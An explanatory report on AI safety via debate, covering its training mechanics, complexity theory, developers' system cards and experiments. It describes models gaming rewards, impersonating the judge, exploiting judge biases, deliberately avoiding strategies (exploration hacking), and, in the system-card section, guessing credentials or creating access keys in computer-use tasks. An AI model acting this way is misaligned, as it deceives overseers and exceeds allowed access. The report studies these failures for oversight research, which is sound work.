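# Why AI safety via debate has not entered frontier model training

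## How debate would train a model and how frontier models are trained now

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI models. Two copies of a model argue about a question, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the method as a way for people to supervise models whose work they cannot check directly. Since then researchers have proved theorems about debate, tested it with human and machine judges, and trained experimental models with it. Yet no frontier developer (a company such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic that builds the most capable models) is publicly known to train its released models this way.

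### A judge who cannot check the answer

For some tasks, a person can show a learning system what to do, for instance by labelling images. For others, a person cannot demonstrate the right behavior but can recognize it. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can tell whether the robot did one. Irving and colleagues aimed debate at harder tasks, where a person can look at a finished answer and still not know whether it is good, because the flaw is too subtle or the subject too unfamiliar. A second model could point out the flaw, but it might also be wrong, so the first model needs a chance to reply. The exchange has to continue until the disagreement comes down to something a human judge can settle.

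"AI safety via debate" gives the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" One model answers Alaska, and the judge cannot know whether a better answer exists. The other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge considers only this line of objections, not every possible destination. A reasonable judge might change sides after each statement, so the debate should continue until one side has no reply left, even if the judge starts to feel sure earlier.

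BlueDot, an organization that runs courses on AI, compares the judge to a jury, whose members know little law or forensics but reach a verdict after hearing both sides. Juries sometimes believe the better speaker, though, and a debate judge might too. The 2018 proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a limited judge can settle far harder questions by watching perfect debaters than by checking answers alone, but they treat its truth for real judges as an empirical question. Telling the truth is the winning strategy if the claim holds, but otherwise the same training rewards the more skilful liar.

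### One training step

Under the original rules, both models state an answer, and the answers may be the same. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics problems, used a version that is easier to follow, in which one debater, the proposer, gives an answer and the other, the critic, argues about it. Both debaters are the same model, called the policy, running under different prompts, so the policy trains against itself (self-play). The judge is a smaller language model that stays fixed during training.

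Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. A training step might go as follows.

1. The proposer reasons privately and writes out a solution: there are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467.
2. The critic sees the question and the written solution, but not the private reasoning. It objects that 15 is still in the total. The proposer counted 15 twice and subtracted it once, whereas the question excludes it, so the 66 must come off twice. That gives 401.
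3. The proposer may answer back, perhaps insisting that one subtraction already deals with the overlap. (Kenton and colleagues ran debates both with and without this rebuttal.)
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues sample eight independent votes. Say two of the eight go to the proposer.
5. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favor, r = 2/8 = 0.25. The critic's is 1 − r = 0.75.
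6. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that well-rewarded responses become more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.

The last step requires several responses to compare, so Kenton and colleagues pick one turn in the exchange, hold everything before it fixed, and sample several responses from that point. About half of each batch trains the policy as proposer and the other half trains it as critic, and both halves update the same weights. No one supplies the information that 401 is right at any point in this process. Kenton and colleagues had the reference answers, but in the debate runs they used them only to measure the effects of training.

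The judge's job in this example is easier than the proposer's because the dispute has narrowed to how the number 15 should be treated. Disputes do not always narrow this far. A flaw in the working does not prove that the final number is wrong, and Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who has spotted a flaw may still have to derive the answer unaided, which removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

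Irving and colleagues specified a zero-sum reward, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses. The rewards r and 1 − r add up to one, but subtracting ½ from each makes them sum to zero without changing which response earns the most. The opposition between the players matters much more than the total. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but recognized that nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base such a reward, so the two could settle on a shared falsehood that sounds consistent.

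The 2018 design uses the critic, the rebuttal and the judge to shape the model's weights. The debate is no longer needed after training, so a deployed model stops after stating its answer.

### The 2018 experiment

Irving and colleagues reported one machine experiment, and it involved no language. It used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image that the judge could not see. Each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. The judge was a small neural network trained in advance to recognize digits from a few random nonzero pixels. The debater won if the network gave their digit a higher score than the other debater's.

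When the network saw six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The game ran once for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar won the image if any one lie succeeded. This rule helped the liar, but the liar also had to name the digit first. When Irving and colleagues dropped that requirement and let the lie change as pixels appeared, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so a good part of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit.

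The experiment did not train the debaters, which chose their moves using Monte Carlo tree search. This procedure tries out thousands of continuations (10,000 per move here) and looks up how the judge would score the result. Only the judge had learned weights, and its training finished before the first debate. Irving and colleagues also assigned the honest and dishonest roles. The experiment therefore shows that honesty beat lying before this judge when both sides searched extensively, but it leaves open whether a learning system would become honest without being assigned that role.

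Two features of the game made honesty easier to defend than it would be in conversation. The debaters could see an image hidden from the judge, and this information asymmetry stood in for debaters who are cleverer than the judge. They also could not fake the pixels they revealed, as they could make false statements in conversation. But the rules still helped a dishonest debater in one way, because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. When the image was a 5, the honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink, so the 5 passed rather easily for an 8.

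### What supplies the reward now

Developers first pretrain a frontier model to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and something scores them. The main methods differ in how they produce that score, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains.

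In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices and scores new responses in bulk. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call RLHF the dominant way of aligning language models with human preferences, but complain that its single score hides why a response did well.

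In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward comes from a language model's judgment. The judge often uses written criteria, either a fixed list of principles, sometimes called a constitution, or a rubric written for the specific prompt. A typical rubric reward for a response y to a prompt x is a weighted sum, Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is that criterion's weight.

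Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks a model's output with a program or a reference answer, for example by running tests on code or matching a final number. This limits it to tasks whose answers can be checked this way. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that open-ended tasks have no ground truth to check against, that human annotation is expensive, and that learned reward models invite reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good.

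Developers' public descriptions, though limited, are consistent with this account. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training toward the values in a written constitution and mentions crowd workers who select preferred responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and attributes some of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes in grading during that stage. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others as signs that rubrics, model-written judgments and programmatic checks are all used in large-scale post-training.

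Debate is a kind of RLHF when a person judges it and a kind of RLAIF when a model does, so it would not add a fourth source of reward to these three. Before scoring an answer, the judge also reads an opponent's attack on it, whereas in ordinary RLAIF the judge reads only the answer. Debate also adds a second player to train. Where a reliable answer key exists, a developer has little reason to use debate because they could use the labels directly, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own mathematics problems.

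The natural comparison for debate is therefore consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. If debate does no better than consultancy, the opponent isn't worth adding.

### Debate without training

Much of the research on debate doesn't train the debaters. In these inference-only experiments, finished models argue, a judge gives a verdict, and researchers count how often the verdict is right. For example, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, and found an advantage for debate only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Such experiments take little compute and measure whether the judge's verdicts would be a decent reward at the start of training. They cannot measure what happens after the debaters have spent thousands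 of training steps learning which misleading arguments persuade that judge.

"Multi-agent debate" usually refers to a different method, in which several models draft answers, read one another's drafts and revise, without any model having to win. The user gets the improved answer. A product that works this way may well give better answers, but its models are not trained on a judge's verdicts.

### Two kinds of accuracy

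Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth, and proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own answer is right. Proposer accuracy is the one that matters in a deployed model, because the user receives only the answer. The two can differ, so judge accuracy is not a reliable measure of proposer accuracy.

Judge accuracy can fall even as the proposer gets much better. Suppose the proposer answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 45 of the right answers and rejects 45 of the wrong ones, so judge accuracy is 90%. After some training, the proposer gets 80 right, but the critic has become so forceful that the judge accepts only 40 of those 80, while rejecting 18 of the 20 wrong answers. Judge accuracy has dropped to 58%. The proposer could still keep improving, because the judge accepts half of the right answers and only a tenth of the wrong ones, so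 training still rewards right answers. Something like this seems to occur in practice. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which proposer accuracy rose even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

High judge accuracy, for its part, can be worthless as a training signal. If the proposer is already right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate and rewards every answer equally. (Kenton and colleagues track a correlation coefficient in place of raw accuracy partly because it is less sensitive to this kind of imbalance.)

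The judge must reward the proposer more for right answers than for wrong ones, and not only on average. Training reinforces whatever earns the most reward, so if the judge nearly always accepts one rare type of wrong answer, the proposer can learn to give that type, even if the judge is sound on everything else. In the single-player runs that Kenton and colleagues used as a baseline, the policy began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge, and its reward went up while its answers got worse. This is judge hacking, which means winning verdicts through the judge's errors rather than by being right. The critic's job in debate is to expose such tricks, but the critic earns its reward from the same judge and can learn tricks of its own. The lopsided format increases this risk because the critic gains from a rejection even when the answer is correct, whereas the 2018 rules allowed a debater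 to agree with its opponent's answer.

### What would count as entering the pipeline

A frontier training pipeline is the sequence of training stages that produces a leading developer's released models. Debate has entered such a pipeline when the developer uses a judge's verdicts on exchanges between two players to update the weights of a model it later releases. The players' rewards from the verdict must be opposed.

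Some training that looks like debate fails this test. The Google DeepMind experiment used debate verdicts to update the weights of a large policy, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, but the resulting model is not publicly known to have become a product. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions for the model to resist. Two AI systems compete there inside a real pipeline, but the attacker is trying to make the model misbehave, and no judge weighs a case for and against an answer. A critic model that only helps a human grader spot mistakes also fails if the grader's verdict does not reward the critic for defeating the answer.

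Applying the test to real products depends on what developers publish, and they publish little about training. Anthropic's system card describes training in a few paragraphs and does not list the rewards used in reinforcement learning. A developer could use debate in post-training and not mention it in such a document.

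## What developers' published documents show about training rewards

Google DeepMind is a natural place to look for debate in a released model, because one group there works mainly on debate and the wider team wants Google to use its research in products. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, review nearly two years of work by the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the company's main group working on existential risk from AI. They write that the team now tries to "focus more on landing things in production". They name some methods that have reached production, but debate is not among them.

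### What Google DeepMind's safety team has put into production

The clearest case is probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a response). The team helped build probes into Google's defenses against misuse of Gemini, a complex change because it affected many parts of the company's infrastructure. The team has also worked with Google's security staff to add monitoring to AI agents that the company uses internally. Both methods are used to monitor models in operation, and neither provides the training reward that debate would provide.

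Shah and Farquhar explain that the team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, since these took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. A newer part of the team, Deep Alignment, now picks projects that it expects to carry over to future systems and works with the Gemini teams to get them into production. Two of its published studies concern supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses, and a third looks at training on synthetic documents to instil positive traits. One of the SFT studies is titled *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. If that title is right, much of Gemini's safe behavior comes from a stage that has no reward, and a debate verdict would have to act at a different stage.

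Debate is part of what the team calls Amplified Oversight, which means helping weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. The Amplified Oversight group spends most of its effort on experiments with various forms of debate. It had not yet published these experiments in July. The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues came out in August and may be part of this work. Shah and Farquhar do not connect any of it to Gemini's training.

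This omission is some evidence that debate has not helped train Gemini. A team that prioritizes production and has a whole group working on debate would have good reason to announce such a use. But Shah and Farquhar cover only one team, and other teams at Google train Gemini. They also say that most of their team's work on developing safety mitigations is unpublished.

### What the developers' release documents describe

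Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, and most of it reports test results. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a few sentences specifically about training, which cover data filtering and the use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it has the model work through many examples of how the Model Spec, its written principles for model behavior, applies to real situations. OpenAI also penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions when they come up in other training tasks. The company is "fairly confident" that grading puts no significant direct pressure on the model's chain of thought, the private reasoning it writes before it answers. These passages do not specify who or what does the grading.

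Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives more detail, mainly because Anthropic studied what the model wrote about its own grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic says a task's grader may be a language model or something else, such as a deterministic reward (a fixed rule that always gives the same output the same score). It measured how often the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions never mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, this happened in most of the long coding tasks. In tasks meant to make the model aligned, helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was around 5% at the end of training. So Anthropic grades alignment as well as skill during reinforcement learning. It does not specify whether those graders see anything besides the response, the detail that would distinguish ordinary RLAIF from debate.

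The same card describes training rewards that encouraged the wrong behavior. Some of the tasks that trained the model to operate a computer opened on a login screen and supplied no suitable password. The model could make progress by guessing common credentials such as "admin" or, in more extreme cases, by creating new access keys. Anthropic noticed this through manual review early in the run and built a test for it. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried more extreme measures in about 20% of attempts. An audit then found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic temporarily removed those environments from future runs and added tasks that discourage hacking.

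Anthropic also has a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples from every step of training and flag episodes where the policy cheated and still got the reward. In one large family of coding tasks, this happened in about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes across recent models. Like the critic in debate, Opus 4.8 looks for flaws in the policy's work, but Anthropic describes it as a way to measure cheating and doesn't indicate that it argues with the policy or earns a reward for winning.

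Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found that its summary of training did not differ meaningfully from those in earlier cards.

Google publishes the least about its rewards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* divides the post-training data into instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. The reinforcement learning category doesn't identify a source of reward, since any reinforcement learning method would produce or use such data. Google (2026) repeats the list almost word for word in a July summary for the European Union of the model family's training data, and Google does so again in a summary for Gemma 4, a model whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* adds "novel reinforcement learning techniques"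 that draw on data from multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, but does not name them.

These documents describe Gemini 3 and earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026, and the company may have trained that newer generation differently.

| Developer and model | Human preference | AI feedback | Written principles or rubrics | Verifiable checks | Debate in the description of training |
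| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not specified | Grading mentioned, grader not specified | Model Spec | Not specified | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Crowd workers select preferred responses | Language-model graders | Constitution | Deterministic rewards | None |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Human-preference data | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None |
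| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Human-preference data | Not specified | Not specified | Theorem-proving data, checker not specified | None, but some techniques unnamed |
| Google, Gemma 4 | Human-preference data | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None |

### How much silence proves

None of these descriptions gives any sign that debate helped train a released model. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a developer using debate would be to mention it. Let u be the estimated chance, before reading a document, that the developer trains with debate, and let m be the chance that the document would mention debate if the developer did. If the document doesn't mention debate, the estimate becomes u(1 − m)/(1 − um). For example, if u is 10%, an arbitrary figure, and m is also 10%, the estimate falls only to about 9%. If m is 80%, it falls to about 2%.

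Most of these documents would probably not mention debate even if the developer had used it in training. OpenAI's descriptions of how it trained GPT-6 Astra don't mention debate, but they don't mention human preferences either, and that isn't enough to conclude that the company has given up RLHF. Since OpenAI may have left out a method as common as RLHF, it could also have left out debate.

Standard wording makes it even harder to tell from developers' documents which rewards they used. Three of Google's documents contain nearly the same sentence about post-training data, so together they provide little more evidence than one. A summary that hardly changes from one Claude model to the next may be accurate each time but too general to show whether Anthropic added a new reward in between.

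The European summaries have a different limitation because they concern data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the types and quantities of training data, and its disclosures also apply to later releases in the model's lifecycle. A developer could fill in such a form completely without explaining how it scored responses. Part of the *Google Transparency Report*, from an index of AI developers' openness compiled by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has the same limitation. One question is about how the developer acquires its data, and under the instructions, RLHF counts as a mixture of human annotation and model-generated data. Debate before a human judge would fall into the same two categories, so even a full answer could not distinguish it from RLHF.

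Developers also withhold some information deliberately. Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to check a draft of the card's alignment section against internal discussions for important omissions, and told it that the company did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information. The review found no material misrepresentation, but the model could have left the omission of a reward method unmentioned if Anthropic considered the method a trade secret. In a risk report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacted some passages because they would reveal commercially sensitive or proprietary information.

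m may be somewhat higher than this suggests, because developers do publicize training methods that make a model look safer, even when the method sets one AI system against another. OpenAI names GPT-Red, the automated attacker it used in training GPT-6 Astra, and reports that the share of hidden malicious instructions the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A company that had used debate to make its model more honest would have a similar result to report. Anthropic's account of the login screens also supports a higher m, since a developer willing to publish an embarrassing flaw in its rewards is not keeping the whole subject secret. Still, publication can lag well behind the work. Google DeepMind's group had been putting most of its effort into debate experiments before any of the recent ones were public, and a debate-trained product could go unannounced for just as long.

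A technical report that does not mention debate is the strongest evidence that debate was not used when it describes the reward for each kind of task, because an omitted method would then leave a visible gap. Developers do not always publish that much detail when they release a model's weights. Google's summary for Gemma 4, for example, is brief. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* cites technical reports from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others, and does not include debate in the reward sources it lists from them. However, the paper is about how to specify rewards for open-ended tasks and was not a search for debate, so its list is weaker evidence than a developer's own complete account of its rewards would be.

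## What the theory of debate promises and assumes

Researchers have proved that debate can let a weak judge supervise much stronger models, but every proof assumes certain conditions. If training runs can't yet meet those conditions, developers have less reason to trust debate as a source of reward.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues proved the first of these results in their 2018 proposal. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only the fairly easy questions in the class P. If a model supplies an answer with evidence that the judge can check, the judge can settle questions in the class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. Each further round of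 argument and reply lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Checking whether one number is prime is quick, but counting all the primes in a huge range is slow. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The proposer must say how many fall in each half of the range, and the critic picks a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left.

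| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Primes in fact | Proposer's split | Critic challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for the critic. The full tree of claims has sixteen leaves, one for each number, but the judge has examined only one of them and done four small additions. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute over a trillion numbers takes about 40 rounds. A proposer who had said six could have given the right count at every split, and the critic could not have won.

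The theorem guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but a given person or language model may not be that judge. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect real learning systems to solve all of PSPACE. They took the theorem as a sign that weak supervision need not limit how capable a model can become. They also hoped that self-play would settle near an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy, but training might be unstable instead. The debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies they no longer meet, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy.

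### When the honest side has limited compute

The critic in the example could identify the wrong half because it could count the primes itself. In a hard enough problem, an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to find the error, which is more than any real model could carry out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that remove this burden. The honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does much less work than either debater. The protocols treat human judgment as a black box that the debaters can predict but the judge must consult. The number of consultations stays constant however long the task is. If a model drafts a legal contract, for example, a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences whether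 the contract runs to ten pages or a thousand. The protocols need two competing debaters because the classic theorems about a judge checking a single powerful prover fail once the computation depends on a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a theorem for human answers that vary at random, and formalized it in the proof checker Lean.

The drawback is that the honest side must write out its reasoning in enough detail that a careful person could, in principle, check all of it. A model that writes software would have to document how and why each piece of its code works. Much of the appeal of the prime-counting game was that nobody had to write out the whole tree.

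### Flaws that neither side can find

Games that examine one subclaim at a time avoid all this writing, but they let a dishonest proposer split an easy question into subclaims so hard that the critic can't tell which one is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with another example about primes. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The proposer claims that x is prime anyway, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one interval does. To show which one, the critic would have to factor x, which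 is too hard for either debater, so it has to guess. The proposer then divides the chosen interval, and the critic has to guess again.

If one subclaim in ten is false at each of five levels of an argument, a critic who guesses which subclaim to challenge at each level will find the flaw, on average, in one debate out of 100,000. The dishonest debater wins the rest, so training rewards lying.

### Prover-estimator debate

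Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the critic's role. In their version, the proposer becomes a prover, which breaks its argument into subclaims, and the critic becomes an estimator, which assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
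3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these don't fit its earlier probability, and the prover named the direction of the error correctly, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it with larger rewards at stake.
5. At the last level, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities as the standard, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was.

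Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 otherwise, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can therefore be uncertain about where the flaw is, whereas the critic had to find it.

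The main theorem guarantees that a good enough estimator exists and needs not much more computing power than the prover. The bound on the extra computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The estimator may need less than the bound, but the proof is reassuring only when q is small. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure that requires the true answers at every step, which nobody could run in practice, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

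An honest prover must know the answer to every subclaim it raises, and its argument must be stable. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being flipped, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the proof fail every time.

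Without stability, a dishonest estimator could make a true conclusion look doubtful by slightly misstating the probability of every subclaim, and no single number would be far enough off for the prover to gain much by challenging it. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones. This makes it less useful but not less safe, since a false argument still loses on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a useful signal appears after roughly a thousand debates, compared with 100,000 for the guessing critic.

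The theory is not yet settled. An earlier preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

### How little the judge reads, and what happens when the judge is wrong

Human time is scarce, so *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how few bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose the dispute is about a computation made of s simple logic gates. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the pointer, which is log₂ s bits long, and then that gate's output and two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. More generally, efficient debates can decide exactly those problems for which the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

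Brown-Cohen and colleagues put this at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. The number depends on the problem (the formula gives 43 for a computation with a trillion gates), but it is tiny in both cases. However, the transcript can be enormous, and the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is a language model whose workings they can't inspect.

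Because the judge reads so little, each judgment matters a great deal. If the judge in the prime-counting game firmly believes 15 is prime, the false total of seven wins, because the judge accepts the one claim that should have exposed it. A proposer who honestly says six loses as soon as the critic steers the dispute to 15. The dishonest debater therefore wins every time, even though the judge is right about fifteen of the sixteen numbers.

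Random mistakes do much less harm than systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models a human judge as giving answers that vary each time the judge is asked, so asking enough times can average out the noise. If people independently answer a question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of 25 answers is right about 98% of the time. But if the question plays on a common bias and they are wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

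Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that such systematic errors can let the dishonest side win. Voudouris explains in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots, which is called judge hacking when it happens during training. An honest opponent can expose the trick, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as one.

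Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors make fairly unrelated mistakes, but can make matters worse when jurors share a bias. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the second effect in panels of copies of one language model. When the researchers prompted most of a panel to hold the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and going from three judges to seven didn't help. The debaters argued for assigned statements and weren't trained against these judges, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage debaters could do by deliberately steering them.

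### What the 2025 safety case asks of a training run

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe where it will be used. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute project, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data center, where it would have to take many bad actions to cause serious harm. The safety case can therefore hold even if the agent makes some errors, provided that debate training keeps them rare. It assumes a protocol like prover-estimator debate and depends on the training meeting four requirements.

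- The debaters must play close to their best. Training has to reach an approximate global equilibrium, since the honesty guarantee applies only there. Falling returns from further training can show that the debaters have settled somewhere, but they may have settled on a poor strategy that neither can improve by small changes.
- Training must have explored enough. A model might deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed check is to keep training one debater against a frozen copy of the other. If the frozen side's reward falls sharply, training had left good moves untried. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee.
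- Human input must be good, which here means that systematic errors stay within some limit. Debate training would need far more verdicts than people can give, so a model would simulate the human judge, and its own systematic errors would have to stay small too.
- Debate training must continue after deployment. The agent's answers and actions would go through debate, and the developer would regularly retrain it on the results, so that it couldn't drift into dishonesty as its work changed.

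To meet the last requirement, the developer would have to keep paying for debates for as long as it used the model, an expense the 2018 design avoids.

Even if a run met all four demands, debate might not suit every question. Buhl and colleagues worry that some truths are learned from experience and are hard to argue for step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment will work. They also worry that a debater could change the meaning of a term from one subclaim to another, and that a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss it. They conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

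### A small test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full attempt to train language models with this protocol. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and stronger commercial models took the place of the human judge. They trained the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, for up to 100 iterations.

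Their abstract reports that the debaters converged to degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The training curves, however, show very little learning. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear trend. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50%.

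On the stated schedule, the prover had about 20 updates, and it started from a model that could not split a claim sensibly. It barely changed, so it can't have learned much of a strategy, degenerate or otherwise. The run also departed from the theory by training the estimator on the stand-in judge's labels instead of a reward opposed to the prover's. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save compute and did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

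They argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but they also list model size as a limitation and say that the results do not refute the protocol. The second reading fits the evidence better. Under the theory, a prover is expected to earn a low reward when it can't find subclaims that it can answer and that support its case. The experiment does show that correct incentives help little until the models can break down an argument and estimate probabilities reasonably well, but it doesn't show how large a model must be to do this.

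### Conditions that training runs have yet to meet

No published training run is known to have shown that its debaters reached a global equilibrium. The Google DeepMind experiment comes closer to a serious test than Guan and Hou's because it used a much stronger policy. Debate improved that policy's answers, but accuracy levelled off below what training on the reference answers achieved, and Kenton and colleagues cannot explain why. The debaters may have reached an equilibrium in which the proposer still makes mistakes, or training may have stalled first. The experiment also split training evenly between proposer and critic, whereas the recommended schedule in the theory of prover-estimator debate is several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong reply.

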